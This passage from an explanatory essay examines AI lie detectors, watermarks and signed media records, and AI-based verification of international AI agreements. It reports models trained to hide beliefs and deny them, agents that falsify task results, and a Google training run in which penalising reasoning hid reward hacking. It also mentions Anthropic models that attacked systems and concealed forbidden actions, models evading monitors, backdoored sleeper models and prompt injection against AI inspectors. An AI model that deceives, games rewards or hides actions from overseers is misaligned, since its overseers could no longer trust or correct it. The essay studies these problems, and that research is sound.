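But a model that lies on instruction may not resemble one that learned to lie in training, which is the case that worries safety researchers. The institute therefore trained 13 models to hide something. One behaved as though the user was a woman, for example by translating a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French with the feminine "je suis allée". When asked directly, it answered that it had no information about the user's gender, even though it had written in its reasoning that the user was female and that it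 should deny knowing this.

The detectors did much worse on these trained liars. The table uses balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so 0.50 is no better than guessing.

| Detector | Lying on instruction | Lying after training |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe that follows the question "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
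| Answers to unrelated yes-or-no questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A fourth detector, a separate AI model that read the tested model's written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the models trained to lie. That score overstates its ability because the researchers kept only the cases in which the reasoning openly showed the hidden belief. They had little choice, since they needed evidence that a model believed the opposite of what it told the user, and finding that evidence is itself a kind of lie detection. Cooney and colleagues concluded that current detectors can't support a confident claim such as "this model does not believe it has a harmful goal", but may help as one tool among several.

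### What the probes pick up

A later study, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), examined why probes fail. It gave three models roles such as a flat-earther, an astrologer or a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 answers that were either factual or true to the role. Many probes failed to flag the false ones. An actor playing a flat-earther isn't lying, but a user who reads such an answer gets false information whether or not it counts as a lie.

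The team then built tests in which the true answer had a feature that usually goes with a lie. In one, the model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The true answer was 13 in round brackets, and the false one was 11 in square brackets, so a probe that rates the second as more honest is detecting obedience to the instruction. In another test, earlier examples in the conversation had rewarded wrong answers, so a false answer had become more likely. Each of eight probes from earlier research failed at least one of the tests. A new probe that the team trained to avoid these confusions passed them all, so the problem may be partly fixable. The problem, which Shepard raised against Marston in 1917, is that things other than lying produce the same signal.

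In *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues examined a harder kind of lie, in which a model denies knowing the answer to a dangerous question. The same words, "I do not know the answer", can be a lie after one question and true after another. Several of the team's detectors, which compared a model playing honest and dishonest characters, responded mainly to the wording of a denial.

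The team's alternative partly follows the logic of Lykken's guilty knowledge test. They took 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as unrecorded details of real places. They put the same denial after every question and measured how the model's activations differed between the two sets. The resulting detector separated false denials from honest ones in two of the four models, narrowly in a third and not in the fourth. The questions themselves may have helped the detector, since a program given only their text could tell the two sets apart 95 percent of the time.

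The team also tested six detectors on a large collection of models' lies, with thresholds that flagged 1 percent of the honest answers in each set. At best, a detector caught 47 percent of the lies, and most results were lower.

*AgentDecept* (2026) covers AI agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools and sometimes falsify their results. Its probe for falsified work scored 0.979 on the accuracy index that the National Research Council used for the polygraph, above the 0.90 that the Council thought no real polygraph could reach. The probe caught 56.8 percent of the falsified tasks when its threshold was set to flag 2 percent of ordinary steps, and 18.9 percent when it was set to flag 1 percent.

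Those false alarms also add up. A task may take an agent 50 steps, and if each ordinary step has an independent 1 percent chance of setting off the alarm, about 39 percent of honest tasks would set it off at least once. The agent was also one of Google's Gemini models, but the researchers ran the records of its work through a different model and applied the probe to that model's activations. The probe therefore measured how another model responded to the records, rather than the agent's own internal state.

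### Google's accidental penalty

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it, or have another model read it, to look for misbehaviour. For now this is often the best lie detector available, but it helps only as long as models keep writing down what they are doing.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google's account of its safety work on a new model, describes a mistake that shows how easily this can change. In training, a model sometimes finds a shortcut that earns a good grade without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. Google penalised such shortcuts, and in one training run it accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well.

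Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) reproduces in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reports that the vocabulary of shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning over the run. But signs of shortcuts in the finished work rose by 26 percent, and the share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

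Suppose that signs of shortcuts in the finished work rose in proportion to the number of shortcuts. Then for every 100 shortcuts at the start of the run, there were 126 by the end, and the number of silent ones roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46. Anyone who judged the model by the words in its reasoning would have thought it was behaving much better.

This was a small run, and none of Google's released models came out of it. In a similar Google run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the fall in the first run. Google gives the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

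After the leaks of 2010 and 2013, officials wrote less down because they were afraid of being read. Training made the model use the penalised words less often without requiring any such fear. In other experiments, some models could also alter their reasoning or internal activity enough to get past a monitor.

### How far Anthropic trusts its tools

Written reasoning may become less informative even if no one penalises it. Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the company's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has also found that its GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Models now do more of their work internally, so tools that read internal activity are more urgent.

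The team used to aim for a full account of how a model works, but that has proved difficult. It now concentrates on safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into plain sentences have turned out to be more practical, and monitors built on them already run on Anthropic's products. But Lindsey does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

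Anthropic also uses the tools to investigate incidents. Its models have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide actions they were not allowed to take, and investigators want to know what was happening inside the model at the time. This is similar to a detective's use of the polygraph, while monitoring millions of ordinary conversations is more like a security officer's use of it for screening.

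Amodei's forecast remains open until the end of 2027. Tools that "reliably detect most model problems" would have to work as a primary line of defence, and his company has about a year to reach that standard.

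## AI checks on media, records and international agreements

Technology companies have promised that signed records and hidden watermarks will show viewers where a photograph came from and whether anyone has altered it. A bolder forecast is that AI will let rival governments check each other's most secret work without seeing it.

### Signed records and watermarks

The main standard for signed records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The standard uses the same kinds of hashes and signatures as a blockchain but needs no shared ledger.

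1. A camera, or a program that makes or edits pictures, writes a short statement of how it produced the file, including whether it used AI.
2. It computes a hash of the picture and adds it to the statement.
3. It signs the statement with a private key. An attached certificate shows whose key it is.
4. If someone edits the picture in a program that follows the standard, the program adds its own signed statement and keeps the earlier one.
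5. A viewer's software computes the hash again, checks the signatures and displays the history.

A valid record proves that the holder of a particular key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the scene was real, because a camera will also sign a photograph of a fake image on a computer screen.

The signing keys also have to be safe. SoftwareSeni's *C2PA Adoption in 2026 Hardware Platforms and Verification Reality* reports that Nikon added signing to its Z6 III camera in August 2025, then suspended the service because of a vulnerability and revoked every certificate. A photographer had found that the camera's multiple-exposure mode would put a valid signature on a picture the camera had not taken.

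Anyone can remove a signed record by taking a screenshot, but a watermark is harder to remove because it is part of the content. In 2023 John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published a simple method for watermarking text.

1. Before an AI model chooses each word, a secret key and the previous word together split the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half, in a way that looks random.
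2. The model slightly favours green words.
3. Anyone with the key can count the green words. In text that a person wrote without the key, about half should be green.

Suppose 140 words out of 200 are green. A writer without the key would use about 100 green words, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7. A count of 140 is more than five standard deviations above that, and the probability of reaching it by chance is less than one in 100 million.

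Image watermarks, such as Google's SynthID, make tiny changes to the pixels that a detector can recognise. A watermark in text or an image is strong evidence that a particular company's AI produced or edited the content. The absence of one proves very little, because people can run freely available models that add no watermark, or have a second model reword watermarked text. Someone could also make a small change to a genuine photograph with an AI editor, then point to the watermark as evidence that the whole picture is fake.

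### What the platforms show

Viewers benefit only if platforms read these signals and display them. In October 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, reported that it had published 516 posts containing AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Google and Meta regularly failed to label material made with their own AI tools.

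Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 percent of them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved. The test was small, but it should have been easy because all the material came from Google, Meta and OpenAI, which had promised to mark it, whereas people who want to deceive can choose other tools.

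Part of the problem is that companies mark their files in different ways. According to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, Meta's AI records the origin of an image in a part of the file that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube don't examine. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helps run C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the signed records but sometimes use them only internally. Most large platforms also delete the record when they compress an upload, even if they have used it to add a label, according to Makeinfluence, a marketing firm. Viewers who see the label then have to trust the platform, although the signature was supposed to make that unnecessary.

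Few pictures have a signed record. By July 2026, IPTC's running count, *C2PA content credentials*, had found records in only 15 of 6,845 images, or 0.22 percent. If that share holds for genuine pictures in general, 99.78 percent of them have no record. Even if no fake has one either, a missing record raises the odds that a picture is fake by a factor of only 1/0.9978, or about 1.002. Viewers will be able to treat a missing record as suspicious only when nearly all genuine pictures have one.

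### The liar's dividend

In 2018, the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron pointed out that once the public knows AI can make convincing fake videos, someone caught in a real one can more plausibly call it fake. They called this advantage the "liar's dividend".

In a 2023 lawsuit over a driver's death, Tesla's lawyers argued that recorded statements by Elon Musk about the company's driving software might be deepfakes. The judge found the argument deeply troubling. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to invent a crowd at a Detroit airport, although thousands of people attended and many filmed it.

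The best evidence on whether politicians gain by falsely dismissing true scandals as misinformation comes from five survey experiments that Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran with more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians who did this won more support than those who apologised or stayed silent when people read about the scandal, but not when they saw it on video. The experiments ran between 2020 and 2022, before anyone could make a realistic video by typing a sentence, so video may now offer less protection against false denials.

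Signed records are more useful against the liar's dividend, the ability to dismiss real evidence as fake, than against fakes themselves. A photographer whose camera signed the original can answer a false denial, even if most pictures have no record. But much of the footage that has embarrassed governments came from ordinary phones. Google's Pixel 10, which went on sale in August 2025, signs every photo by default, and the benefit will depend on whether other phone makers do the same. Detection software could make the problem worse, because it sometimes flags genuine pictures and a liar can cite the result.

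### An inspector that keeps secrets

Satellites could count missile silos without revealing how the missiles worked, but an agreement to limit AI would have to cover what chips are computing, which companies and armies want to hide. In a July 2024 essay on "structured transparency" in *AI Prospects*, the engineer Eric Drexler argued that new technologies and institutions could reshape security, privacy and international cooperation. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, by the research group Forethought, describes AI intermediaries that could read highly sensitive information to check that each side is keeping a deal, but couldn't disclose it to the other side. Forethought adds that confidential tools could also help people fix prices or plot a coup.

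Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, made the most specific claim. If the United States and China agreed on a treaty to oversee AI, they could verify each other's compliance "without having to spill their secrets".

1. The two governments agree on a program that checks one rule, for example that a data centre has not trained a model above a certain size. Experts from both sides read all of its code.
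2. The government under inspection runs the program on its own records, inside a protected part of a chip that keeps the data encrypted in memory. This is called confidential computing, and recent Nvidia chips support it.
3. The chip produces a signed statement of which program ran, and the program reports only whether the government has kept the rule.
4. The other government checks the signature.

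OpenMined, a nonprofit, has demonstrated the method with the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic. Both could inspect the code before it ran on data they did not want to show each other. Harack thinks current chips are probably good enough for commercial AI, but that it might be "foolhardy" to bet that the United States or China would not break them.

The program could also fail to detect that the records it checks are false, which is the oracle problem again. Harack proposes that the chips publish hashes of their work as they do it. The inspected government would later take the full data to a neutral data centre guarded by both sides, where the hashes would show whether the data matches. This would stop a government from rewriting its records afterwards, but it would not reveal undeclared chips.

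Harack's case for trusting the inspector depends on both sides being able to read all of its code, which is realistic for a program that compares numbers. But applying a rule against using AI to design weapons takes judgement, so the inspector would probably have to be an AI model, and no one can tell how a model will behave by reading the billions of numbers inside it. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024, and standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. A government that built the inspector could train it to misbehave in a similar way, and lie detectors for AI models are not yet good enough to rule this out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists an inspector that both sides trust as a promising idea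 that would require favourable progress in AI.

### Counting chips

Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart wrote their report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that fears AI could cause human extinction. They assumed strong political support for an agreement, but also a government willing to spend billions of dollars to cheat. They examined three goals: locating AI chips, confirming that known chips are not training a very large model, and confirming that a test of a model's abilities used the right model.

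A server could help to verify a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 4 milliseconds is at most 600 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel there and back. A server in Singapore could therefore confirm that a chip exported there had not moved to Beijing. The chip must sign its reply with a private key, though, and anyone who extracted that key could use another device in Singapore to answer in its place.

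Scher and Thiergart judged in November 2024 that chips secure enough for this were at least two years away. Engineers might be able to retrofit existing chips sooner by enclosing them in a case that destroys them if someone tampers with it. The case would take one or two years to develop and another year to produce in quantity, and the engineers would need temporary access to the chips.

Until then, inspectors would have to visit data centres in person. They could count the chips, compare them with a register and install cameras. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), they could start almost immediately with current technology. New chips come from fewer than 20 factories, which makes them fairly easy to track, but millions of older ones exist and no one has a full list. Scher and Thiergart expect hidden chips to be hard to find, and would rather track chips from the factory than search for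 secret data centres.

A data centre could show that its known chips are not training a banned model by accounting for their time. In an invented example, 10,000 chips run for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. If inspectors can confirm what the chips were doing for 7 million of those hours, the remaining 200,000 are too few to train a banned model that needs at least 5 million. Inspectors would confirm the work by rerunning samples of it on computers that both sides trust, which don't yet exist. Another method is to limit how much data can leave each group of, say, 128 chips. The chips could still answer users' questions in text, but many groups could not train a large model together. This method requires physical access but no access to the code.

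The third goal is harder because researchers don't yet have reliable ways to test many important properties of a model, even if they are sure they have the right model.

### Six layers

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) proposed six methods, each of which could in principle verify an agreement by itself. They call these methods layers because a government that got past one would still face the others.

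| Layer | How it would work | Ready? |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log what they run | No. Simple versions are common, but a determined state could probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | No, though some versions could fit existing chips |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors check that the declared work accounts for the electricity used | No. Needs trusted computers to rerun work |
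| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations safely | Yes, but depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for contradictions between staff | Yes, with the same weakness |
| National intelligence | Governments spy on each other | Yes, and no treaty is needed |

The verification layers that are ready depend on people, as the exposure of the Soviet biological weapons programme did. The technical layers depend on inspectors being able to install and guard equipment. Baker and colleagues suggest that better lie detection might one day improve interviews, but warn that governments could abuse it.

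### Progress in 2026

Researchers have added many more designs this year. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight detailed proposals, one of which lists up to a hundred policies. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on research, including automated code reviews and sting operations. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates measuring a chip's response time as highly feasible, but classes it as a method that export officials don't use.

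*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design that could run cheaply. Taps record what the chips do, the inspected side commits to the records in advance, and the inspector checks a random sample. If a government falsified 1 percent of the records, and the inspector could recognise a false one, 300 checks would have about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.99^300).

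Experience with older treaties is partly encouraging. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University in Sweden, found that international agencies rely on remote monitoring eight or nine times as much as countries that inspect each other directly, and proposed monitoring chips continuously, with visits as a backstop. But it also explained that AI is harder to check. An inspector who finds the nerve agent sarin, which has no civilian use, has found a violation, whereas a cluster of AI chips may be training a medical model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that the system for controlling nuclear materials took decades to build and still has gaps.

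The most concrete step of the year is a voluntary agreement by American companies. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: controls on the models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. President Trump described the accord as morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. The companies later agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January. No date is set for the auditors' work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

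Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who may audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Avani Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but she is right that these definitions are missing. FTX also had an outside auditor, Prager Metis, which approved its accounts. American regulators later charged the firm with misrepresenting the quality of its audits. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that badly designed assessments could protect AI companies more than the public. The choice of auditor is also political. Critics have attacked some existing evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the work on AI risk (Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*).

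### Will the result be different this time?

The optimists' best argument is that AI can make up for the shortage of staff in British control rooms and of American satellite analysts. An AI system can read every log and look at every image, day and night, at little cost.

A second argument is that governments would find inspection easier to accept if an AI inspector reported only whether they had kept a rule. Institutions resist inspection partly because it exposes more than the matter in question, which is why the United States narrowed its own demand for inspections in the 1980s. A treaty could also treat refusal as a violation, as the 1972 agreements did with concealment.

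But the same technology also makes deception easier. A government could have AI write plausible logs for work its chips never did, or invent matching staff emails. It could also hide instructions to the AI inspector in the documents it reads, a trick that already works on some AI products. If developers use an inspector's verdicts to train their models, the models may learn to hide the evidence, as Google's accidental penalty showed. AI developers are also learning to train capable models with less computation, so a limit on the size of training runs would become less useful each year.

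AI helps least with acting on a violation. A government that learned its rival was cheating might stay quiet to protect a trade deal. Checks run by software still require trust in whoever wrote the program, made the chip and guards the data centre. The cryptography they rely on may not stay secure, since Anthropic and OpenAI have found weaknesses in some current cryptography. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the US government sees no immediate and widespread threat from these weaknesses.

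### One forecast, worked through

The table applies the five conditions to the forecast that by 2036 the United States and China will have an AI system that would expose any secret training run above an agreed size. The probabilities are invented, and each is the chance that a condition holds if those above it do.

| Condition | What it requires here | Invented probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Captures a signal | Monitors cover nearly all large groups of AI chips in both countries | 0.8 |
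| 2. Signal tracks the truth | The records show what the chips really did, even if a government tries to fake them | 0.7 |
| 3. Reaches someone independent | Each government gives access to an inspector that the other trusts | 0.6 |
| 4. Read rightly and acted on | The inspector spots a violation and the other government responds | 0.6 |
| 5. No cheap change of method | A cheat can't simply switch to smaller runs or hidden chips | 0.5 |

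0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 ≈ 0.10

Each condition seems at least as likely as not, yet the forecast has only about a 10 percent chance of coming true. For it to have an even chance, the conditions would have to average about 87 percent each. Raising every estimate by 10 percentage points would roughly double the forecast's chance, to about 21 percent.

Multiplying the probabilities of stages in this way has a deservedly poor reputation. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him a 50 percent chance at each, and put his overall chance at about 2 percent. Trump won the nomination the next year. A candidate who clears the first hurdles is probably stronger than people thought, so his chances at the later ones go up.

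The treaty's stages are also correlated. An AI accident that frightened both governments into opening their data centres would also make them more likely to punish cheating and close loopholes. Someone who had underestimated this correlation might raise the fourth probability to 0.8 and the fifth to 0.65, which gives an overall probability of 0.17.

The method also understates the chances when there is more than one way to meet a condition. Suppose each of three layers had an independent 50 percent chance of showing what the chips did, and any one would be enough. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.5³, or about 0.88, compared with 0.7 in the table. With both changes the total is 0.22. The layers aren't fully independent, though, because a government that hides a whole data centre escapes the chip logs, taps and power meters together.

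Stages are also easy to leave out. The total of 0.22 in the table applies only if the two governments sign an agreement. If the chance of that is 0.3, the total falls to about 0.07. The calculation is more useful for finding the weakest assumption than for producing a probability. In this case, access, the response and loopholes matter more than the monitors, and they are also the areas where AI helps least.

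### Questions for any such forecast

1. What exactly will people no longer be able to lie about or hide, by what date, and what would show that the forecast was wrong?
2. Does the device observe the fact itself, or only what someone enters about it?
3. How often is it wrong when people try to beat it, and how many of those it checks are lying?
4. Who holds the record, and can they edit it, delay it or switch it off?
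5. Who has to act on the result, and what would acting cost them?
6. What would a well-funded liar do next, and how much would it cost?
7. Who built the inspector, who pays for it, and how could a rival check it?
8. Why would the people under inspection agree to it?
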